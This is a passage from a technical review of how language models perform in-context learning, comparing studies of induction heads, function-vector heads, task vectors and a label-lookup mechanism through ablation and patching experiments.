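Olsson and colleagues did not measure in-context learning by accuracy on tasks. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, averaged over many texts. With the sign that later papers use, this is

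token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

where L is the negative log-probability of the correct token.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of text. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which can't combine two heads in sequence, did not show this jump. They did show it when the researchers changed the architecture so that attention could match on the preceding token directly.

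Ablation gave the strongest evidence, but only for small models. In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference. The evidence for the largest models included no ablations, only correlation, analogy and a few striking examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token test and could also match lines by category, putting about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type.

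Olsson and colleagues were cautious about extending the ablation results to models with MLPs, which include practically all language models in use. They wrote that in-context learning in such models is "a complicated function of which heads are ablated" and not a sum of the heads' contributions. For example, an MLP might use the outputs of two heads but work tolerably with either one alone.

The token-loss difference is an imperfect measure. Ablating most of the other heads in small attention-only models increased it, apparently because ordinary prediction got worse and left more room for context to help. The difference was also about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one. Large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so a comparison that starts at the 50th can't detect it.

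### How many heads can go

An early study of a large model measured accuracy on tasks instead. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, pruned OPT-66B, a Meta model with 4,608 attention heads, and tested it on 14 tasks, mostly commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. They scored each head by

importance = average of |a · ∂L/∂a|

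where a is the head's output and L the loss on the correct answer. This estimates, to first order, how much the loss would change if the output were zero. They then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important.

Removing up to about 70% of the heads hardly changed average accuracy. That leaves roughly 1,400 heads, many more than the 100 that Todd and colleagues used for Llama 2 70B's function vectors. But the 1,400 had to handle everything the tasks required, including processing the question, and the 70% figure also held for prompts with no examples, so 1,400 isn't a count of the heads that learn from examples. It also isn't a minimum, since Bansal and colleagues note that this kind of greedy pruning is not optimal. And because the score uses an absolute value, a head that works strongly against the right answer counts as important.

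The important heads tended to be good at prefix matching. Removing the least important 20% of heads left most of the model's total prefix-matching score intact, and the score fell steeply only after 40% had been removed. Bansal and colleagues took this as support for the idea that induction heads do more than literal copying. The results would look the same if few-shot accuracy depended on some other kind of head that happened to score well on prefix matching.

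### Removing one kind and keeping the other

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, set out to separate these possibilities. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. Every head got two scores:

- The induction score is the share of its attention that goes to the token induction would copy, on 50 random tokens repeated once, averaged over 1,000 such sequences.
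- The function-vector score is the effect on shuffled prompts by which Todd and colleagues ranked heads.

They called the top 2% of heads on the induction score induction heads, and the top 2% on the function-vector score function-vector heads. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so a 15% overlap is only three. In the smallest Pythia, the top 2% is a single head. Despite the small overlap, the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

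Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 others to measure accuracy, with ten examples per prompt. They ablated 1% to 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its mean, starting with the highest-ranked induction heads or function-vector heads, and compared the drop in accuracy with that from ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than ablating induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. Ablating induction heads still lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads.

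That last result could be due to the correlation, because removing the top 10% of induction heads also removes some strong function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, but as they went down the induction ranking they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it badly. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

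The experiment gives good evidence that larger models can do these tasks without the heads that only do induction. It gives weaker evidence about heads that do both induction and function-vector work, because the rule always keeps them in place when induction heads are removed. The comparison also slightly favours function-vector heads, because their score selects heads for their effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score selects heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. Using separate tasks for evaluation doesn't remove that advantage. High function-vector scores don't explain the trend with size either, since they did not rise consistently in larger models and Llama 2's were very low.

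### Why the two measures disagree

In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, the reverse of the ranking for few-shot accuracy. The gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference.

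*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same reversal in three further models and measured the damage at each position in the text. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads hurt early predictions more than removing induction heads did, but that damage then levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. The token-loss difference subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so any damage common to both cancels out. If an ablation adds 0.2 nats to the loss at both the 50th and the 500th token, the difference between them doesn't change.

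A training experiment points the same way. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model that got no credit for predictions an induction head could make. They left a token out of the training loss whenever it and the token before it had already occurred together in the text, which excluded 31.7% of tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. (Leaving out the same number of tokens at random gave 93.5%.) Its token-loss difference got worse over training, but it could still learn tasks from examples:

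| Accuracy with five examples | Normal training | No credit for copying |
|---|---|---|
| 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 34 tasks, correct answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three sentence-level tasks | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| The same three, correct answer absent from the examples | 4.7% | 18.1% |

The overall averages don't show the large loss of accuracy on the sentence-level tasks. These tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one has often already appeared in an example, and the normally trained model seems to have depended on copying it. Labelling sentences "foo" and "bar" is an extreme case, because the model can only get the labels from the prompt. Copying may matter far more there than for antonyms or capital cities, even if the heads responsible match sentences by class rather than by repeated tokens.

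### Heads that change during training

The two kinds of head may be connected. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of each Pythia model and found that induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a high function-vector score to a high induction score. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept improving afterwards.

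Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. Induction may be a simple mechanism that helps the model learn a better one, which then replaces it. Or function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention is divided. They prefer the first conjecture because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy. However, it doesn't account for the function-vector heads that had low induction scores at every checkpoint.

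Şahin and colleagues' model partially tests the stepping-stone idea. It had fewer and weaker induction heads and showed no sudden jump, yet it still developed function-vector heads, and its few-shot accuracy still depended on them. When the correct answer was absent from the examples, it began to learn tasks at about the same point in training as the normal model. A sharp induction phase is therefore not necessary. However, the model kept some induction heads, so a little induction might still help.

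### Copying tokens and copying words

The random-token test detects only literal copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words, such as "waxwing", which is split into three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". They built prompts in which such a word was about to recur, patched each head's output at the token just before it, and measured the rise in the probability of "ax" one position later. A head that copies only the next token should raise the probability of "w" but not of "ax".

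This gave a ranking of "concept induction heads", and few of the top heads also ranked high for token copying. Token heads attended to the next token, and concept heads to the end of the next word. In Llama 2 7B, removing the top token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but left translation intact. Removing the top concept heads impaired performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left nonsense copying intact. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because the two groups of heads are redundant for that task. With 32 token heads removed, the model began to paraphrase sentences it had been asked to repeat. Results were similar in Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B but less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

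In each Llama model, the same head ranked first as both a concept head and a function-vector head, though the correlation across all heads was weak. Feucht and colleagues separated the two roles by patching head outputs between translation prompts. When they moved concept-head outputs from a Spanish–Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt, the model gave the Chinese word for "child". When they moved function-vector-head outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian prompt, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. Translating a word from examples requires both the word's meaning and the target language, so neither kind of head is solely responsible.

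Function-vector heads may themselves perform induction, on something more abstract than words. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.82 between function-vector heads and "symbolic induction heads", which continue abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a function vector for ABA to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. When the seven symbolic induction heads were removed, the vector still raised accuracy to 65% for ABA, and removing them made no difference for the pattern ABB. The vector can evidently replace much of what these heads contribute, but it could not replace nine later heads that retrieve the item itself. Without those nine heads, accuracy fell to 13% for ABA and 29% for ABB.

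### When removing induction heads does hurt

Two further studies removed induction heads and found that few-shot accuracy fell substantially. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, adding snippets of repeated random tokens to some models' training text while holding compute constant. At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction appear in earlier layers but did not consistently improve few-shot accuracy. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of Todd and colleagues' tasks and depended most on its induction heads. Removing the top induction head in each layer lowered its score by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. In the models trained with snippets, removing the top induction heads lowered the score by 8.7–14.5%. A strong induction score therefore doesn't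 show how much a model relies on a head.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, divided the work of labelling a sentence differently, into recognising which labels are possible and learning which one fits the query. They scored heads for recognition by how much of their output lies in the space spanned by the labels' output vectors, and for learning by how far the output within that space points from the wrong labels towards the right one. Across seven classification datasets, removing the top 3% of recognition heads from Llama 3 8B reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads cut accuracy by about 30% but left most answers valid. Induction heads overlapped mainly with the recognition heads, and removing them had a similar effect.

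The main differences between the experiments are these:

| Study | Largest model | Induction heads removed | Heads protected | Damage to few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Steinhardt | 7 billion | 1–20% of all heads | Top 2% for function vectors | Close to random above 1 billion |
| Sabry and Belz | 1 billion | Top head in each layer | None | About five times random |
| Yang and colleagues | 34 billion | Top 3% | None | Large, mostly from invalid answers |

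Only Yin and Steinhardt protected the function-vector heads, and without that control they also found more damage than from removing random heads. With it, the damage came close to random only in models larger than Sabry and Belz's. Many of the heads Sabry and Belz removed were also barely induction heads. In their 1-billion-parameter model trained on natural text, only 12 of the 30 had a positive copying score. In Yang and colleagues' classification tasks, the labels recur in the prompt, so copying is more useful.

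The effect of removing heads also depends on the model's architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* tested one model that gained layers during training and another that reused its layers in a loop. Removing many induction heads while protecting function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more in these two models than in a standard one. The choice of score matters too, even within a single kind of head. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports that two rankings of heads for function vectors agreed on only five or six of the top ten, and that picking heads by the raw size of their output gave vectors that never produced a correct capital city. A list of the heads that matter for in-context learning may therefore not carry over to a different score, control or model.

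It may not carry over from accuracy to the margin either. Suppose a recognition head adds 3 to the logits of both "foo" and "bar". It contributes nothing to the margin between them, but without it the model might answer with some other word. A learning head that adds 0.3 to the logit of "bar" alone shifts the margin by 0.3 nats wherever it is active, but changes the answer only on prompts where the two labels' logits were close.

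## Spread over tokens, layers and prompt formats: where one vector falls short

A function vector leaves a lot out even if it is built from the right heads. It comes from one token of the prompt, is added to the network at one layer, and is averaged over prompts in one format. A task can be spread over several tokens, layers or prompt formats without the number of heads changing.

### Tokens

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of the task throughout the prompt instead of only at the end. They used three Gemma 3 and three Qwen3 models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and wrote every example in the form "Q: true A: false". They ran two tests on the tokens that all examples share: "Q", the colon after it, the line break, "A" and the colon before the answer.

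In one test, they trained a linear classifier to identify which of 14 simple tasks a prompt was about from the residual stream at one token. Once the prompt had at least one full example, the classifier was almost always right, whichever token it used. It also did well on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, so it wasn't relying only on topic words. In the other test, they copied the residual stream from a token to the same token of a prompt with no examples, as Hendel and colleagues had done with the final arrow. The model did the task when they copied the residual stream at the colon before the answer. With the other tokens, accuracy was close to zero on most tasks, even at the best layer for each token.

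A classifier can therefore find the task in places where copying the activation does nothing. But when Li and colleagues moved the residual stream from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer, this partly restored performance on some tasks. The colon after "Q" evidently already held some usable information, although it had no effect there.

In Gemma 3, the vector improved with more examples on 12 of the 14 tasks, and roughly kept pace with the model's accuracy when given the examples directly. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words ("snake, gold, indigo" → "two"). The models got much better at both with more examples, but with 32 examples the vector still recovered less than half of their accuracy. The vector did keep pace on giving the position of the colour ("monkey, oryx, white" → "third") and the length of a word, so numerical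 answers alone don't explain the failure. Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs a running tally, which the model may not condense into one token.

The same two counting tasks failed in Qwen3, along with English–French translation and picking the first of five words. Task vectors and function vectors typically work for the last two in older models, so whether one vector can capture a task depends on the model as well as the task.

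Tasks with several parts show the limits more clearly. One task asks for the French translation of the first word and the antonym of the second, so that "liberal, continue" gives "libéral, stop". With the vector from the colon before the answer, the models did the first part and failed at the rest. Li and colleagues then copied the residual stream at the comma between the two answers from a prompt with eight examples. This gave 20% to 46% accuracy on the next answer, depending on the model, and under 2% on any answers after that. Putting the colon's vector at the comma gave less than 1%. The models seem to prepare each part of the task only when they reach it. Even the comma's vector did worse than vectors for single tasks, which may mean that the second part needs information from both the colon and the comma.

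*Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a different kind of spread over tokens. The study tested LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, on rules that no single example can determine, such as labelling strings of more than five letters 1 and shorter ones 0. One example raised the model's accuracy on capital cities from 0% to 70%, but the model needed more than seven examples to pass 80% on string lengths.

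They compared two ways of moving the rule into another prompt. One was to copy the task vector from the final arrow. The other was to copy the residual stream at every example's answer into a prompt with the same number of examples but random answers. Chance is about 50%:

| Rule for answering 1 | Examples | Task vector, averaged over prompts | All answer positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than five letters (only "a" and "b") | 78% | 61% | 66% |
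| More than five letters (any letters) | 72% | 56% | 63% |
| Digit is 5 or more | 64% | 62% | 60% |
| Second number at least as large as the first, 8 examples | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| The same, 16 examples | 71% | 56% | 61% |

Copying all the answer positions did better than the single vector on four of the five rows, but the single vector was slightly ahead on digits. Neither method recovered the full gain over chance from the examples. The differences between the methods are modest in raw accuracy but larger as a share of that gain. On strings of any letters, the answer positions recovered 13 of the 22 points and the single vector recovered 6.

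Zheng and colleagues also found that, for capital cities, copying the answer positions worked best in earlier layers and copying the final arrow worked best in later ones, as if the information had moved from the examples to the end of the prompt. They did not see this shift for string lengths. For a rule like this, comparing each query with the examples directly may work better. In the "foo" and "bar" prompts that Gao and Gao studied, the label tokens likewise store the class of their example.

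### Layers

Todd and colleagues had seen little benefit from putting each head's average output back at its own layer instead of adding their sum at a single layer. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) found a clear benefit in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that state the task as an instruction, such as "Find the antonym". Putting the averages of 20 heads back in their original places beat the summed vector in every model, by up to 15.6 percentage points, even though the summed vector was added at whichever layer worked best for each model.

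The choice of heads made at least as much difference. Besides the usual ranking, which patches one head at a time, Pham and colleagues used one that estimates, from a single backward pass through the network, how much the answer depends on each head's attention to the words that define the task, such as "country" in an instruction about countries. This second ranking selected mostly different heads and raised accuracy by up to 19.4 points. The advantage disappeared when they chose a separate set of heads for each task, so the second ranking seems to be better at finding one set that works for all tasks. The small overlap between the two selections is another sign that several quite different lists of heads can produce a working vector.

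Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, went further and used every head in GPT-J. They gave each of the 448 heads a weight and built a separate vector for each layer:

v(ℓ) = Σⱼ ω(ℓ, j) · ā(ℓ, j)

Here ā(ℓ, j) is a head's average output, as in a function vector, and ω(ℓ, j) is its weight. The weights were trained by gradient descent to make the model answer correctly on prompts with shuffled labels, while the model itself was left unchanged.

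The result was more accurate than four other kinds of vector in 29 of 30 comparisons, which covered 15 tasks with and without examples in the prompt. On prompts without examples, the gains over an ordinary function vector were often large:

| Task | Function vector | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| English–French | 23.4% | 53.5% |
| Product–company | 29.3% | 66.4% |
| Antonyms | 35.2% | 53.5% |
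| Landmark–country | 60.9% | 71.1% |
| Finding place names | 37.9% | 27.3% |

Part of the gain must come from the training, which used 10,000 samples per task and optimised directly for the right answer. An ordinary function vector involves no such training. The experiment therefore shows how much the heads' average outputs can do with tuned strengths, which may be more than they do in normal use.

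The weights don't rank the heads either. Saglam and colleagues found that they lay between −3 and 3 with no visible pattern. But the weights started as random draws from a standard normal distribution, 99.7% of which fall in that range. Without a penalty on large totals, a head that does nothing useful can keep its starting weight, so the final weights may still contain much of the initial noise. Hu and colleagues' fit for addition had such a penalty and did single out a small set of heads.

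### Prompt formats

"Q: Japan A: Tokyo" and "Map a country to its capital city" specify the same task. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt. They followed Todd and colleagues' method, except that for instructions they replaced the shuffled labels with either unrelated text to which the model assigned about the same probability or instructions for other tasks. The instruction vectors raised accuracy without examples from under 20% to over 50% in the best models.

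Most of the heads were different, however. The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is small but not accidental. The top instruction heads also had weaker individual effects, which Davidson and colleagues take as evidence that instructions are spread over more heads.

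Adding both vectors usually gave higher accuracy than adding either one. For some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so some of the benefit comes from adding a stronger vector, and the higher accuracy doesn't prove that the two contain different information. Strength may also explain why Li and colleagues could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3 on prompts without examples. They suspect that the vectors are too small relative to the residual stream, which grows from layer to layer.

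Changing the format of the examples can alter the vector even when the heads stay the same. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They tested seven relations, including antonyms, plurals and causes, in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The function vectors depended much more on the format than on the task. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question.

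Patching gives mixed evidence on whether the model handles the two formats separately, even though their vectors are perpendicular. Opiełka and colleagues patched head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into scrambled open-ended prompts in English, and the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. Three of the five strongest heads in this test were also among the usual top five. In the opposite direction, the best head raised the probability by only 0.02.

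A small shared part would be enough to explain this. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a task part of length 1, with all parts at right angles. Two tasks in the same format then have a cosine similarity of 9/10, while the same task in two formats has a similarity of only 1/10, even though both vectors contain the same task part. Opiełka and colleagues read the low similarity as evidence against a shared linear representation in these heads, but it doesn't rule out one that is small compared with the format part.

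The researchers found heads that represent the relation more consistently. They scored each head by whether its outputs were more alike for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different relations, regardless of format. In all four models, none of the top five heads on this score was among the top five for function vectors. They call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

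To compare the two kinds of vector, they mixed antonyms with English–French translations in one prompt and added a vector for antonyms, multiplied by ten in Llama 3.1 70B. Given "salty", this model's first choice was the start of the French translation, at 49%, while "sweet" had 2%. The vectors had these effects, in percentage points of probability:

| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
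|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (starts of French words for "sweet") | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

Unlike the concept vector, the function vector carried over the language or layout of its source. But concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, and patching individual concept heads did not restore a scrambled task. They can strengthen a task that the prompt already contains but apparently can't start one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads may detect the relation for other heads to act on, or may be a backup. Patching one head at a time can't settle which is right, since it can miss heads that only work together.

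### The rank-one argument

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* gives a mathematical reason to expect one vector to fail on certain tasks. It analyses a much simpler system than a language model, a transformer that consists only of attention layers without the softmax and learns to solve regression problems. Each prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = Wxᵢ, where W is a hidden matrix, and the model has to predict Wx for a new x. The argument goes as follows:

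1. With the best possible weights, one attention layer estimates the matrix as W′ = y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ, up to a constant, and predicts W′x. Each term has rank one, meaning that all its outputs lie along a single line. The sum of n terms can have rank n.
2. The task vector is a weighted mixture of the examples, so it consists of an input x* = Σβᵢxᵢ and an output y* = Σβᵢyᵢ with the same weights.
3. In a prompt without examples, this mixture acts as the only example. The estimate is then W′ = y*x*ᵀ, which has rank one, and every prediction is a multiple of y*.
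4. Now suppose the task has to turn x into y and also y into x. Both must be multiples of y*, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W′ to y gives W′y = cW′x = cy = c²x. This has to equal x, so c is 1 or −1.

A rank-one map can therefore swap x and y only if they are identical or exact opposites. The paper treats copying as an example of the first case and antonyms as an example of the second, and predicts that one vector will fail on other tasks that go both ways. It tested this on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt:

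| Task | Vector, one way | Vector, other way | Examples, both ways mixed | Vector, both ways mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| Present and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| English and Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Antonyms | | | 83% | 73% |
| Copying letters | | | 100% | 98% |

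Upper and lower case is the clearest example. The model does the mixed task perfectly from examples, but with the vector it gets the case wrong about half the time, though it still finds the right letter. French is less informative because the model struggles with the mixed task even with examples.

The pattern matches the prediction, but the proof can't fully explain it. Taken literally, step 3 would also rule out one-way tasks. If every output is a multiple of y*, no single vector could turn both "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", yet Llama-7B does this with one vector 91% of the time. In a real model, the vector mostly selects an operation and later layers work out the answer. One vector may be able to select "make it upper case" or "make it lower case", but not "do whichever applies to this letter". Antonyms also run in both directions, but may work because the model has already learned "opposite"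 as a single operation.

The paper also tests replacing the residual stream in Llama-13B at every arrow in a prompt, using a separate task vector for each, instead of only at the last arrow. With four examples in the prompt, accuracy on the two-way tasks was 67.2% with no vector, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with one at each arrow. The small gain isn't strong evidence for or against the argument, because the examples in these prompts already allow a rank above one.

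### A different vector for each query

A function vector is also the same for every query, which matters most at the end of the network. Adding a fixed vector v after the final rescaling changes the margin of "bar" over "foo" by w·v, the same number of nats on every prompt. This can correct a general bias towards "foo", but it can't change which queries favour "bar" more than others. In a middle layer, a fixed vector can affect queries differently, because later layers can combine it with the query.

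Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, let the vector at the last layer depend on the query x:

v(x) = T · h₀(x)

Here h₀(x) is the model's final hidden state without examples, and T is a matrix fitted by regression to predict from h₀(x) how adding examples changes that state. The regression uses hidden states from 256 unlabelled queries, each run with and without 30 examples in the prompt. Once T is fitted, the model no longer needs the examples.

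Average accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on eight text-classification datasets was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 63.5% |
| Function vector | 66.8% |
| Task vector | 70.8% |
| Query-dependent vector | 75.5% |
| 30 examples | 82.7% |

The new method closes about 60% of the gap between no examples and 30, compared with about 40% for the task vector. Letting the vector vary with the query probably explains only part of the improvement, because the new method also works at a different layer and, unlike the older methods, fits T to the exact change that the examples cause.

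Kwon and colleagues also compared label probabilities, which better reflect how strongly the model prefers an answer. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities the model gives with the vector and those it gives with the examples. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The query-dependent vector had the lowest divergence on all eight datasets. In a separate comparison, going from 64 to 256 queries raised accuracy from 72.2% to 75.2% and cut the divergence from 0.229 to 0.147.

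This accuracy requires a less compact representation. A function vector for Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, while T is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. T comes from 256 queries, so its rank is at most 256, but specifying it can still take up to about two million numbers.

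## A retrieval mechanism with about ninety reader heads

A fitted matrix can reproduce the examples' effect on each query without showing how the model produces it. Arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" make the mechanism easier to study, because the model has to find the examples that resemble the query and reuse their label. Gao and Gao traced this lookup through Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and found that some steps depend on a few heads and others on dozens.

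### Earlier accounts of the lookup

An earlier account of the same task needed only twelve heads. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, had Llama-7B and GPT-J label sentences "foo" or "bar". In each model they picked out six heads that favour "foo" and six that favour "bar", then set the weights of one group to zero:

| | Accuracy when "foo" is correct | Accuracy when "bar" is correct |
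|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, intact | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| Without the "foo" heads | 0.01% | 99.2% |
| Without the "bar" heads | 99.3% | 35.4% |
| GPT-J, intact | 81.4% | 94.1% |
| Without the "foo" heads | 10.6% | 99.9% |
| Without the "bar" heads | 98.9% | 51.4% |

The reported fall in accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4% averages only the four cases in which the removed heads favour the correct label. In the other four, accuracy rose. Without its "foo" heads, Llama-7B answered "bar" almost every time, which would be right on half of a balanced set. The ablation mostly changed the model's general preference between the two labels, so it gives little evidence about how many heads compare the query with the examples.

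The attention patterns are more relevant. When Yu and Ananiadou swapped the labels, the "foo" heads in Llama-7B attended 22% less to the "foo" tokens and 125% more to the "bar" tokens. But the examples that matched the query always came last in these prompts, so some of the shift may come from a bias toward recent labels.

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) describes the lookup in three steps, using Llama 3 and Falcon models with up to 70 billion parameters. The model encodes each sentence, merges the result into the label that follows, and copies from the labels whose sentences resemble the query. In Llama 3 8B, blocking attention from the end of the query to the labels lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, while blocking the same number of random connections lowered it by 0.06 points. Removing the examples lowered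 it by 17.9 points, so more than 40% of their benefit survived the blocking and must have reached the answer by other routes.

### From the examples to the answer

Here is a prompt of the kind that Gao and Gao used, with food as one class and praise as the other:

```
The rice was steamed with ginger -> foo
A touching and clever play -> bar
The best concert in years -> bar
The beans simmered overnight -> foo
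The fish was grilled with lemon ->
```

In Qwen3-4B, the answer "foo" comes about as follows:

1. In the middle layers, about twenty class-writing heads add the class of each example sentence to the residual stream at the label after it. The first and last labels now carry "food".
2. At the final arrow, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write the class of the query, which is also food.
3. Sixteen heads in layers 1–9 detect that a label has occurred before. Other heads bring this information to the final arrow, where it opens the lookup.
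4. Reader heads, mostly in layers 21–29, attend from the arrow to the labels whose class matches the query's, and copy the identity of those labels.
5. Heads in the last six layers do most of the work of raising the logit of "foo".

An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position. The better the match, the more of that position's value vector the head copies. In this mechanism, a label token's key holds the class and its value holds the label's identity.

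To separate the two, Gao and Gao patched only the keys or only the values that eight reader heads used. When the patch came from a prompt with the labels swapped, patching the values changed the margin by −2.16 nats and patching the keys changed it by +0.56. When the patch came from a prompt with the example sentences swapped and the labels left in place, patching the keys changed the margin by −0.55 nats and patching the values changed it by +0.10.

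The table gives the main test of each step in Qwen3-4B. The random controls are sets of the same size from the same layers.

| Step | Intervention or measurement | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class at the labels | Patch the labels' keys and values in layers 21–29 from a prompt with the example sentences exchanged | −2.35 nats, out of −2.87 for the whole exchange | +0.08 nats with sentences of the same class |
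| Class of the query | Patch two heads from a prompt with a query of the other class | −0.53 nats, out of −1.33 for the whole flip | Under 0.05 nats for random pairs |
| Repeated labels | Ablate sixteen heads | Repeat signal falls from +18.3 to −0.3 | At most 0.7 for random heads |
| Lookup | Ablate twenty readers | −0.74 nats | +0.02 nats for random heads |
| Writing the answer | Add up the direct contributions of heads in layers 30–35 | −1.12 nats of the −1.33-nat flip | None, since this is only accounting |

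Writing the class at the labels seems to work better when spread over several layers. In SmolLM3, Gao and Gao added the class direction by hand on tasks the model can't normally do. Adding it at layer 16 raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while splitting the same total over four layers raised it by 0.56. Doubling the total reduced the one-layer gain to 0.20 nats and increased the four-layer gain to 0.69. Later layers apparently process each contribution before the next one arrives.

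The two query heads write a direction nearly orthogonal to the one that marks the labels (cosine similarity 0.07). But 64% of the pair's output (by squared length) lies in the space of directions that change which labels the readers match, compared with 4% for a random space of the same size. When Gao and Gao held the search vectors of layers 24–35 at their normal values, the pair's effect shrank from −0.53 to −0.04 nats, so nearly all of the effect depends on where later heads attend.

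### The signal that a label has repeated

With one example per class, Qwen3-4B retrieves the correct label only about 20% of the time. Accuracy rises to 60–80% with two examples per class and 96% with six. It depends on whether any label in the prompt repeats. A label that occurs once is still retrieved correctly if the others repeat.

When no label repeats, the readers attend mainly to the first token, which acts as an attention sink, a position that takes up attention a head doesn't use elsewhere. One strong reader puts 91% of its attention there on prompts with four different labels, but 21% when labels repeat. In three strong readers, adding the repeat signal to a prompt without repeats lowered the sink's attention score relative to the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 nats, which multiplies the ratio of attention on the matching labels to attention on the sink by about 6 to 38. Adding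 random directions instead changed this relative score by at most 0.2 nats.

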